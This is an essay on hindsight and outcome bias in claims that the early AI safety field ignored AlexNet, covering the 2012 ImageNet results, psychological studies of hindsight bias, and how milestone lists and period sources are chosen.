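# Hindsight bias in judging which AI milestones were ignored

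## What it means to call an AI milestone ignored

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises what a photograph shows. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet in 2012 with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and won that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Few researchers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and nearly all did afterwards. Histories of AI therefore often date the present era from this result. Histories of AI safety sometimes add the criticism that the people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI ignored AlexNet.

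The reproach may be fair, or it may be a product of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was beforehand. Which it is depends on what happened in 2012 and what "ignored" means.

### The 2012 contest

The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, began assembling in 2006. Each year from 2010, the organisers gave teams about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, then scored their programs on unseen images. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, traces the Toronto entry to Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would improve with more data and in 2011 persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer with two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house.

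In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with eight layers and 60 million parameters. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Training the network once took five to six days.

The main measure in the contest was top-5 error, the share of test images for which all five of a program's best guesses are wrong. A program that ranks "leopard" fifth for a picture of a leopard, behind four other cats, gets that picture right. The best Toronto entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%.

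Some accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 16.4% instead of 15.3%. Both figures are correct, because the team submitted two entries, which the results page of ImageNet (2012) lists separately. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a single network made errors on 18.2% of images, and that averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the error to 16.4%. For the 15.3% entry, they added two more networks, which they had first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, some 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The Tokyo team's description of its entry mentions no extra images, so 16.4% against 26.2% is the closer comparison of methods. The paper also reports an error of 17.0% on the test images of the 2010 contest, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published since.

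The Toronto team entered the 2012 ImageNet competition as "SuperVision", and the name "AlexNet", which came later, does not appear in the team's 2012 paper. A search for "AlexNet" in documents from 2012 will therefore find almost nothing, whatever people thought of the result at the time.

In 2012, the AI safety field (the people and organisations working to prevent serious harm from advanced AI) consisted of a handful of small groups. The best known were the Singularity Institute in California, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A centre for the study of existential risk was starting up at Cambridge. Much of the discussion took place on a web forum, LessWrong, where most contributors had other jobs. The research was largely philosophical and mathematical. It concerned the goals a machine more capable than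 humans might pursue and how its designers could specify those goals safely, usually without assuming a particular way of building the machine. Few people in the field trained neural networks for a living.

### What the claim leaves open

The claim "AI safety ignored AlexNet" is too incomplete to be true or false. It does not specify the event, the audience, the response the audience should have made, or the response window (the period within which a reaction counts as a response).

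The event could be the contest result, Krizhevsky's talk about it at a conference in Florence in October 2012, or the published paper. It could also be the broader discovery that large neural networks trained on graphics cards outperform hand-designed methods. That discovery has no single date. Hsu notes that DanNet, a network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, had already won four image recognition contests in 2011, on smaller datasets, so a critic who means the broad discovery should also ask how people reacted to DanNet. If the critic means the whole rise of deep learning over the following decade, they are faulting people in 2012 for missing something that had not yet happened.

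Whether a milestone counts as ignored can depend on whose reaction is being judged. Many computer vision researchers at Florence doubted AlexNet at first, but they plainly did not ignore it in the long run, since they rebuilt their discipline around it. The AI safety field is harder to assess because its membership was unclear. Staff at the Singularity Institute belonged to it, but it is less clear whether an occasional commenter on LessWrong did, or a machine learning researcher who worried about AI risk in private. A critic who counts only the institutes' staff leaves out any reaction from that researcher, which makes the field look less attentive than it may have been.

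Responses to a milestone vary in how much effort or commitment they require. A person can read the paper, mention it in a forum comment, revise a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, take up a new research topic, leave a job, or redirect a grant. A critic who says a milestone was "ignored" usually means that one of the more demanding responses was missing, while a defender may consider a forum comment enough to show that it wasn't.

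The time allowed for a response has to depend on the kind of response. A comment takes minutes, but a new research programme needs a year or more of reading and recruitment before there is anything to publish. If the limit is one month, nearly every AI milestone counts as ignored by nearly everybody. Without a limit, nobody counts as having ignored AlexNet, because the whole field eventually turned to neural networks.

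Suppose that one researcher at an institute mentioned AlexNet online in November 2012, but the institute didn't change its research plans until 2015. Two historians could agree on these facts and still disagree on whether the institute ignored AlexNet, if one counts a milestone as ignored when nobody mentions it within a year and the other when nobody changes their research within two years.

Even with all four parts in place, "ignored" can describe three different situations. In the first, nobody in the audience noticed the event, and the fault lay in how the field kept watch on AI research. In the second, people noticed the event but gave it little weight. Any fault then lay in their judgement, and depends on whether that judgement was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people did respond, through a change of career or some private investigation, but no dataset of the field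 records what they did. The historian's data is then incomplete, and the field is not at fault.

Silence in the written record is consistent with all three situations and does little to distinguish them. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who noticed the result had a one in five chance of writing about it publicly. That person would stay silent with probability 0.8, while someone who never noticed would certainly stay silent, so one person's silence multiplies the odds that they never noticed by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. Silence from a whole group is stronger evidence. If ten people had all noticed, and each independently had the same chance of writing, the probability that all ten stayed silent would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. The inference therefore depends on how readily these people wrote about results outside their own subject, which a historian has to find out separately.

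### Hindsight bias

People who judge the AI researchers of 2012 today know what AlexNet led to, which those researchers did not. In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the first direct test of how such knowledge affects judgement. A medical journal reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event unfamiliar to them, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of these groups had false information. Students told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and students told that the British had won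 gave it 57.2%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won also gave that outcome a higher probability, 38.4% compared with 21.3% among students told no outcome, and the same happened with both kinds of stalemate. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

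Fischhoff grants that learning how something turned out can be a good reason to revise one's view of how likely it was. A historian may reasonably conclude from the last decade that AlexNet was important. But some of the students were given false reports of the outcome, and the same 150 words cannot have pointed to all four outcomes at once, so the students were interpreting the evidence to fit the outcome they had been told.

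The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students told of a British victory gave this fact 5.78, and students told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. The AlexNet paper has a similar remark in its introduction, that its results could be "improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips). Today that reads like a forecast of the next ten years, but a reader in 2012 had no sign that it deserved more attention than the paragraphs on pooling or normalisation.

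Fischhoff's other two experiments come closer to what a historian does. In the second, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as they would have done without it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had never seen it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, ignorant of the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome credited the others with 8.7 points more foresight than those who had not read one did. Neither figure is significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so trying to set the knowledge aside made little difference.

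Hindsight can distort memory in the same way. Fischhoff also reports a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. People who now say they saw AlexNet's importance in 2012 may be sincere but mistaken, and so may people who blame themselves for missing it.

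Psychologists often express the size of hindsight bias as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it do. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as populations or dates. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35.

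Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) found the bias among 890 participants, with a *d* of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) found no significant difference among 431 participants in Brazil, and a *d* of 0.12 when all its comparisons were pooled. FORRT's catalogue entry on replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a second failed replication from 2024, whose design is so similar to the Brazilian study's that both reports may describe the same data.

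On balance, the bias looks real and moderate. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), says it makes people "unduly harsh on themselves and others", which is good reason to distrust a feeling that AlexNet's importance was obvious. But a shift of about ten points is too small to make a clear signal out of nothing, and some people do miss clear evidence, so the bias doesn't justify dismissing the criticism that people ignored AlexNet. Participants in the experiments had known the outcome for a few minutes and had no stake in it, whereas anyone judging AlexNet has lived with its consequences for years. That could well make the bias stronger, but these studies did not measure it.

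*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, ends by observing that its networks still had "many orders of magnitude to go" to match the human visual system. In the prologue to a later reprint, the same researchers wrote that AlexNet had set off an "overdue paradigm shift" in computer vision, and that many vision researchers had not appreciated how much better general-purpose learning scales than careful engineering by hand. Hindsight may not explain the change of tone, since Hinton, a co-author, had championed neural networks since the 1980s and may have thought the shift overdue all along. But a historian who wants to know how AlexNet looked in 2012 should give the original paper more weight than the prologue.

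### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias affects judgments of how predictable an event was. Outcome bias is judging a past decision by its result instead of by what the decider could know. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles together with their results. The students understood that they had all the decider's relevant information, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the same effect.

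A critic shows hindsight bias about AlexNet by saying that anyone who read the contest results in October 2012 could see that neural networks would take over AI. That claim overstates what the evidence showed at the time.

Outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result, can arise even when a critic doesn't overstate how likely that result was. A safety researcher might have read the same results, put the chance that this line of work would lead to advanced AI at 5%, and gone back to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. A critic might accept that 5% was a sensible estimate and still call the choice a blunder because neural networks succeeded.

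It would still be fair to criticize the same researcher for not spending a few weeks learning about neural networks. Even at 5%, that time might have been well spent, given how much was at stake. This criticism relies only on what the researcher knew then, so it would be equally valid if neural networks had failed.

### Three claims in place of one

If "AlexNet" refers to the Toronto team's contest result of October 2012, "AI safety ignored AlexNet" could mean several things, each of which evidence could confirm or refute. The first two claims below cannot both be true, and the third is compatible with either.

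1. By the end of 2013, nobody on the staff of the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute had noticed the result. One dated email, forum comment or set of slides from a staff member would refute this.
2. Staff at those institutes had noticed the result by the end of 2013, and through 2014 they left their forecasts and research plans as they were. Confirming this takes proof that they knew of the result as well as a comparison of their plans before and after. Whether they were wrong to leave the plans alone is a further question, and the answer depends on what they could have known.
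3. By the end of 2015, nobody in the AI safety field had changed jobs, research topics or funding because of the result. A single documented case would refute this, including a private one that no dataset of the field contains.

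## Choosing milestones without using later fame

All three claims take AlexNet as the milestone. Historians chose it years later because of what followed, and choosing milestones that way can determine the conclusion before anyone examines how the AI safety field responded.

A person who lists AI milestones today picks results that later proved important and leaves out those that looked just as impressive when they were new but did not lead to further advances. The safety field may have ignored them too, but nobody criticizes it for that because the results have been forgotten.

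### An invented example

Suppose that AI researchers published 200 results in one year. To a well-informed outsider, 20 looked striking and 180 looked routine. A small safety institute had time to follow up ten. It picked ten of the striking ones, with no way of telling which would matter. A decade later, eight of the 200 are famous, and only four of those eight had looked striking. On average, such an institute would end up with this record:

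| How the result looked | A decade later | Results | Followed up | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | Famous | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Striking | Forgotten | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Routine | Famous | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Routine | Forgotten | 176 | 0 | 176 |

A critic who counts only the results that are famous today finds that the institute ignored six of eight, or 75%. The rate falls to 50%, or ten of 20, if the critic instead counts the results that looked striking at the time. The difference comes from the four famous results that had looked routine. Only about 2% of routine-looking results became famous, so the institute would have had to follow up every published result to be sure of catching all four.

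The other two ignored milestones did look striking, so the criticism is stronger there. But the institute had to pass over ten striking results, including these two. The other eight came to nothing and don't appear on today's list.

The forgotten results also provide a comparison group. The institute followed up half of the striking results that became famous and half of those that didn't, so its choices don't show that it was either good or bad at spotting importance. If it had followed up ten of the 16 forgotten results and none of the four famous ones, the critic would have a better case, because picking at random produces a record that bad only about 4% of the time. Today's list can't distinguish an institute with terrible judgement from one that never followed up anything, because both would score zero out of four.

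### A forgotten breakthrough

In June 2013, months after AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference, CVPR (2013), gave its best paper award to six Google researchers for a fast object detector. Most detectors then spent much of their computation on convolution, the filtering step that AlexNet also used. In *Fast, Accurate Detection of 100,000 Object Classes on a Single Machine*, Dean, Yagnik and colleagues (2013) replaced that arithmetic with table lookups. They reported a speed-up of about 20,000 times on the same hardware, enough for one machine to look for 100,000 kinds of object.

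Boing Boing covered the work in *Machine vision breakthrough* (2013), which quoted the researchers' explanation that others dealt with the heavy computation of convolution by using it sparingly or by resorting to "exotic" hardware such as GPUs. Krizhevsky had trained AlexNet on GPUs, and other researchers soon did the same.

An outsider in the summer of 2013 had good reason to pay attention to this paper. It had won a top prize, had a famous company behind it and reported an improvement of four orders of magnitude. It would be hard to find a critic who blames the Singularity Institute for ignoring it. If the institute did ignore it, any assessment of how the institute treated AI results should include that, along with whatever it did about AlexNet.

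### How Epoch AI builds its list

Many accounts of AI's history rely on a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field. The database began with 123 "milestone" systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to measure how fast the computing power used in training had grown. It now covers 3,731 models, 1,128 of which Epoch AI marks as notable. Epoch AI says the projects that use the database include the history of artificial intelligence by Our World in Data, a statistics website.

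Epoch AI's *Inclusion* currently requires a model to have reliable documentation and a learning component, and to have been trained. Such a model counts as notable if it meets any one of six criteria, only some of which people could have used at the time.

| Criterion | Usable at the time? |
|---|---|
| More than 5,000 citations | No, since citations take years to build up |
| Historical significance | No, since the evidence is later models, reviews and textbooks |
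| State-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark | Mostly yes |
| Training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model to date if that is more | Yes, if "to date" means up to the model's own release |
| More than one million monthly users | Yes, once the users have arrived |
| Staff discretion | Only by staff who don't yet know what followed |

AlexNet was cheap to train and was not a product, so it could not qualify by training cost or number of users. State-of-the-art performance is the only fixed criterion it could have met in October 2012. It meets the criteria for citations and historical significance only because of what other people did later.

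The rule on historical significance openly selects systems for their later importance. Epoch AI explains that many neural network breakthroughs performed worse than other methods when they were new but influenced later work. Its example is the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines built to learn with a neural network. The database includes it even though it has no paper of its own. Such systems are like the famous results in the invented example that looked routine. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that nobody can describe an event by its later consequences while it is happening, and "historically significant" is a description of that kind.

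Citation counts are hard to use because both the threshold and a paper's count can change. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older document, set the threshold at 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's data page still gave that figure in 2026, when the documentation already said 5,000. A paper with 3,000 citations is therefore notable only under the lower threshold. It may also pass 5,000 in a few years, and a historian who then consults the list will find a milestone that people had "ignored", although it was on no list at the time.

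Choosing models by state-of-the-art performance can still favour those that later became famous, even though a record can be identified on the day it is set. Epoch AI accepts a benchmark as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A historian could check the last two criteria for 2012 without knowing anything about later years. But Epoch AI can only apply its rule to models it has found, and it finds candidates in literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited papers and the bibliographies of notable papers. A record that nobody mentioned again is unlikely to appear in these sources. For the years before 2010, Epoch AI relied mainly on textbooks and reviews, and it warns that coverage of models outside deep learning is especially thin.

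Sevilla and colleagues found their criteria hard to assess for models from 2020 onward, which were at most two years old, so they selected those models subjectively. A historian trying to reproduce the choice people faced in 2012 would have the same difficulty with every model.

Sevilla and colleagues also found AlexNet less exceptional than its reputation suggests when compared with results from the years before it. "Drastic improvements over previous results are not rare" in machine learning, they write, and they list several. In 2010 and 2011, Dan Cireşan and co-workers made large gains on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov's group beat all competitors on a language task built from the *Wall Street Journal*. Partly for these reasons, Sevilla and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2010, though they grant that the date is debatable. A critic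 testing how the safety field responded to striking results should include these earlier ones.

The database can still serve its original purpose of measuring growth in computing power. Its "frontier" label also relies on almost no knowledge of later fame, because Epoch AI gives it to models that were among the top ten by training compute when they came out. A historian can apply that rule to any year for which records survive. However, it selects the results that needed the most computation, which are not always the ones that impressed people.

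### How memory thins out the past

A list of milestones also depends on when someone writes it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory later built DanNet, made this point against his own argument in 2006, six years before AlexNet. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* places the great turning points of human history at intervals that keep halving, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa some 40,000 years ago through agriculture, writing and printing to the personal computer. If the pattern continued, the intervals would shrink to nothing around 2040.

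Schmidhuber then imagines historians doing the same in 1525. They might have started with printing in Europe, around 1444. The European discovery of America came 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. If each gap is half the one before, the total approaches 48 + 24 + 12 + ... = 96 years, so history should have converged around 1540. The historians would have filled in the pattern with other recent events that seemed important to them but are now mostly forgotten.

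His explanation is that people may give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length. The period between four and eight lifetimes ago would get about as much space in history books as the period between two and four lifetimes ago, though it is twice as long. The number of events remembered per year would then be inversely proportional to how long ago the year was. If this held exactly for AI, a year with 14 entries on a list written one year later would have one entry on a list written 14 years later. AlexNet might seem to stand alone in 2012 partly because later lists dropped other results from that year.

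Schmidhuber put the idea forward as a question and did not test it. He also told readers to take his list with a grain of salt, since he was born in 1963 and hoped to see the convergence he was predicting. One entry is a mathematical theory of universal AI that his own research group had helped develop, and he asked whether anyone would consider it a milestone in the future. Like anyone naming milestones in his own time, he knew what excited him but couldn't know whether the excitement would last.

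A more recent list has the same pattern. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 128 milestones since the taming of fire, 25 of them supplied by ChatGPT and then checked by hand, and condensed them into 14. The last is AI, placed in 2023 because Modis dates each milestone by when society began to feel its effects. Under that rule, there was no AI milestone in 2012 for people to ignore. Modis notes that milestones crowd into recent times and that such lists are subjective, and wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates to try to reduce the subjectivity. But living laureates all look back from about the same date, so asking more of them does little to reduce a bias that comes from the date.

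### Landmarks named in 2014 and 2015

Lists that people wrote at the time cannot select on what happened afterwards. Two of them come from people who worried about advanced AI.

In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, warning that few people were preparing for the risks of AI. Its examples of recent landmarks were self-driving cars, a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (IBM's Watson, in 2011) and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. The article did not mention AlexNet or deep learning.

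This somewhat supports the view that safety advocates had missed AlexNet's importance. Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI and was well placed to know about the ImageNet result, which was 19 months old. All four wanted to convince readers that AI was advancing fast, so they had a motive to use their best examples.

They were also writing for newspaper readers and began with the film *Transcendence*, which was then in cinemas. Such readers had heard of Siri but would have needed an explanation of ImageNet. The article introduces its landmarks with "such as", so they are examples, not a ranking. Speech recognition, on which all three assistants depended, was also changing. By early 2012, according to Sevilla and colleagues, its leading laboratories had come to expect major advances from deep learning. The article is good evidence of what a well-informed person thought would impress the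 public in 2014, but weak evidence of what Russell knew or privately thought important.

Lists of AI milestones can also lose entries over time. Histories written today seldom count Google Now and Cortana as milestones, and nobody asks whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded adequately to Cortana.

Russell and Tegmark wrote about the subject again within a year, this time with Daniel Dewey and for readers who worked in AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) opens with "remarkable successes" in six areas: speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering. The article was the basis for an open letter that nearly 7,000 people signed.

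Image classification comes second on this list, so at least three people concerned with AI risk counted it among the field's successes by 2015. This refutes any claim that the whole safety field was still unaware of progress in image recognition. The article names tasks rather than particular systems, so it doesn't show when they noticed this progress or which results they had in mind. They may have meant AlexNet or the more accurate networks that followed it.

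A mention in the article's opening paragraph does not amount to a change of research direction. When Russell and colleagues discuss how to prove that AI systems behave correctly, they treat neural networks as one kind of system among several, and the works they cite on neural networks date from 2006 and 2010.

The change between the two lists could reflect another year of progress in image recognition, a different readership, or Dewey's part in the second article. Two documents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

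### Drawing up a period list

Any single document reflects its writer's purposes, so a historian can do better by combining several kinds of source and setting the procedure before starting the search.

1. Choose the sources and a closing date, such as the end of 2013, without first checking whether AlexNet is in them.
2. Write down every AI result that the sources single out, using the names of the time. For AlexNet that means searching for "SuperVision", "deep learning" and the names of the Toronto team.
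3. Decide in advance how much support a result needs, for instance two independent sources of different kinds.
4. Where earlier scores exist, measure how far the result departed from the trend.
5. Look for the audience's response to every result on the list, with equal effort and the same response window, and only then compare the results that later mattered with those that didn't.

The fourth step doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about importance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied it to the ImageNet contest by calculating how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three years if progress is measured by the fall in the error rate, four by the fall in the logarithm of the error rate, and six by the rise in one divided by the error rate. All three are below the ten years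 that the project counted as a large discontinuity. But the contest had run only twice before, and AI Impacts concedes that so short a record leaves the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". On this measure AlexNet was a big jump but not an extreme one, and the number of years is uncertain.

For the other steps, each kind of source has its own bias. Newspapers and magazines prefer products, robots and contests that readers can picture, and they exaggerate. Boing Boing announced that a single processor could recognise 100,000 objects, but Dean and colleagues reported a mean average precision of about 0.16 across those objects, where a perfect detector scores 1. The article also mentioned that the paper had won a prize, so it doesn't count as independent of the CVPR award. *The New York Times* had covered deep learning in November 2012.

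Magazines that publish annual lists at least commit to a fixed number of choices. MIT Technology Review's *The 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013* (2013) appeared six months after the ImageNet contest. It included deep learning alongside smart watches, memory implants, temporary social media and Baxter, an industrial robot. The magazine named Microsoft and IBM as well as Hinton beside the deep learning entry, so it was honouring a method that several groups were using. The magazine's editors call the selection "entirely subjective" in *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2013). They had no nominations or judges and drew on their own reporting from the previous year.

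Lists like this also include many things that achieve little, which makes them useful for the comparison in the fifth step. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, wrote in *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies*, for 2015, "Our predictions are not always right." A writer for Gizmodo Australia reviewed a list of leading research that *Scientific American* had published in December 2005, and judged that only two of its 16 medical discoveries had by then produced a drug or a hospital procedure. Medicine is slower than software, so the figure doesn't carry over to AI. Historians have used diplomatic cables to study how well people recognise important events as they happen.

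Experts choose the winners of conference awards, and some committees explicitly consider a paper's likely influence. Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet in 2012 at the conference now called NeurIPS, which also gave two awards for student research that year. NeurIPS lists the criteria for those awards as quality, originality, clarity and "expected future impact". One award went to a paper on graphical models, which represent how variables depend on one another, and the other to a paper on sum-product networks, which make calculations with probabilities tractable. Two more papers received honourable mentions. AlexNet was not among the four, although two of its three authors were graduate students and it was probably eligible.

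Ten years later the same conference gave AlexNet its Test of Time award. According to Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, the programme chairs chose it unanimously. A historian who counts "conference awards" without separating those given to new papers from those given in retrospect would be using later fame to choose milestones. CVPR lists both kinds on one page, with the best paper of 2013 above the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours older papers that have proved influential. The 2012 decision does not necessarily mean that the committee expected AlexNet to have little influence. A committee that weighs originality and clarity can pass over a paper it expects to be influential, and the AlexNet paper combined techniques that mostly existed already.

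A 2013 survey asking researchers which recent results had impressed them would be better than any of these, because it would reach people who neither write for magazines nor sit on committees. If such a survey exists, its wording and response rate matter as much as its answers. Asking people today to recall what impressed them in 2013 is not a substitute.

Missing records distort all of these sources unevenly. Sevilla and colleagues note that little-cited papers are harder to find the older they are, and that companies disclose less about commercial systems than universities do about theirs. Famous work is also more likely to be preserved. The Computer History Museum published AlexNet's source code in 2025, thirteen years after the contest, and a losing entry from the same contest is unlikely to get such care. A historian should therefore search for the less famous results first and, if few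 records of one survive, consider poor preservation before concluding that nobody cared at the time.

A period list also leaves out results whose importance only specialists could have seen. A critic may argue that a field worried about advanced AI ought to have employed such specialists, and a list of what impressed the public would not refute this. But that criticism is about whom the field hired, so the critic would need evidence about the field's choices before 2012.

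Even the few sources described here suggest that the charge should be that the safety field ignored deep learning, as people described it in 2013, because people had already picked it out as a milestone by then. Coverage in a national newspaper and a place in a magazine's annual selection qualify deep learning for a list of milestones from 2012 and 2013, and a conference prize qualifies the Google detector. The ImageNet result on its own has a weaker claim, based mostly on its winning margin.

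## How AlexNet looked between 2012 and 2014

The organisers of the ImageNet contest sent preliminary results to the participants on 8 October 2012. According to ImageNet's announcements, they discussed the results at a workshop in Florence on 12 October, during the European Conference on Computer Vision, and published the full results the next day. Over the following two years, vision researchers, machine learning researchers, companies and newspapers reacted to neural networks, but often to results other than AlexNet's.

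### Computer vision researchers

According to the organisers' workshop slides, which ImageNet still hosts, the contest drew 107 registrations and 30 submissions. The Toronto talk came last, with half an hour of discussion. Krizhevsky was speaking to computer vision specialists, but his team's slides begin with a diagram of a single artificial neuron and a definition of a neural network, apparently because the team did not expect everyone in the room to know what one was.

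Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a standing-room-only crowd at the AlexNet talk. Afterward Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks more than 20 years earlier, reportedly told the room that the result was "an unequivocal turning point" for the field. If so, at least one person saw its importance that day. But the remark comes from the journalist Cade Metz, whose history of the field appeared almost a decade later, and LeCun had hoped for such a result for most of his career.

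LeCun's (2013) slides for a summer school in July 2013, nine months after Florence, partly support the story. He dated the mainstream way of recognising objects, in which experts design the features that a program looks for, to "2006 - 2012", so he was already teaching students that this approach belonged to the past.

Others were less sure. Fei-Fei Li, who had created ImageNet, recalls in a memoir that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reports that researchers at the workshop "vigorously debated" what the result meant. The main question was whether a network that could name the subject of a photograph would also help with object detection, which requires locating every object in a scene. Jitendra Malik, one of the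 paper's four authors, had been among the sceptics and later recalled two further doubts: that other groups might fail to reproduce the result, and that the training method was not guaranteed to find a good solution.

Vision researchers could test most of this, and within about a year they had done so and shown that the result was reproducible. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014), a history of the contest, counts 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The "vast majority" of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. At least eight teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%, and the winner, Clarifai, reached 11.7%. Groups from Oxford and Amsterdam, which had lost to AlexNet in 2012 with error rates of 27.0% and 29.6%, lowered them to 15.2% and 14.3%.

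Girshick and colleagues addressed the question about detection. Their program picked about 2,000 candidate regions in each image, ran each one through a network of AlexNet's design that they had first trained on ImageNet, and used simple classifiers to decide what it contained. An updated version of their paper reports a mean average precision of 50.2% on a standard detection test. An earlier system with the same method of choosing regions but hand-designed features had reached 35.1%, so the gain came mostly from the network.

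The same paper compares its system with the Google detector that won the CVPR prize in June 2013. Dean and colleagues had reported about 16% precision, at five minutes per image, when their system also had to look for 10,000 irrelevant kinds of object. Girshick and colleagues estimated that their own system would take about a minute and keep a precision of 59%. That may be one reason later lists of milestones leave out the Google detector.

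Other researchers found that a network trained on ImageNet was useful well beyond the contest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, retrained only the last stage of their network and beat the best published results on two other collections of images. In April 2014 the machine learning blog Nuit Blanche, in *Deep ConvNets; "Astounding" baseline for vision*, reported on a Swedish group that had applied ready-made features from such a network to a range of recognition tasks. The group had put the word "astounding" in its paper's title, and the post remarked on how rare such wording was.

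Nobody could yet explain AlexNet's success in July 2013, when Fergus said in the talk *Training Large Convolutional Neural Network Models for Image Classification* that there was "no clear understanding of why" large convolutional networks "perform so well".

By the end of 2013, vision researchers would have told an outsider that AlexNet's method worked and carried over to related tasks. In October 2012, the month of the contest, the answer would have depended on which researcher the outsider asked. Expecting people outside the field to have recognised AlexNet's importance that month means expecting them to have been faster than many specialists.

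### Machine learning and industry

Machine learning researchers had less reason to be surprised by AlexNet, because neural networks had already taken over much of speech recognition. In his slides, LeCun dates the end of the older approach in speech recognition to 2011, a year before the change in computer vision.

Around New Year 2013, the machine learning researcher John Langford called 2012 a great year for deep learning and described its progress as "a significant capability breakout", which is a rare event in research. He listed four signs: victory in a data science competition, wide adoption in speech recognition, support from industry and, last, gains in image recognition. He advised that deep learning was now worth investigating for practical applications with a lot of data. This was high praise from someone with no obvious stake in the method, but it did not single out AlexNet and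 was about what deep learning was good for at the time.

Programmers who argued about the contest online that autumn were as divided as the vision researchers. One said that a neural network revolution in computer vision had begun, while another objected that the network had won a single competition among seven teams. The first was right, but people on such forums predict many revolutions, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that this one could have been foreseen.

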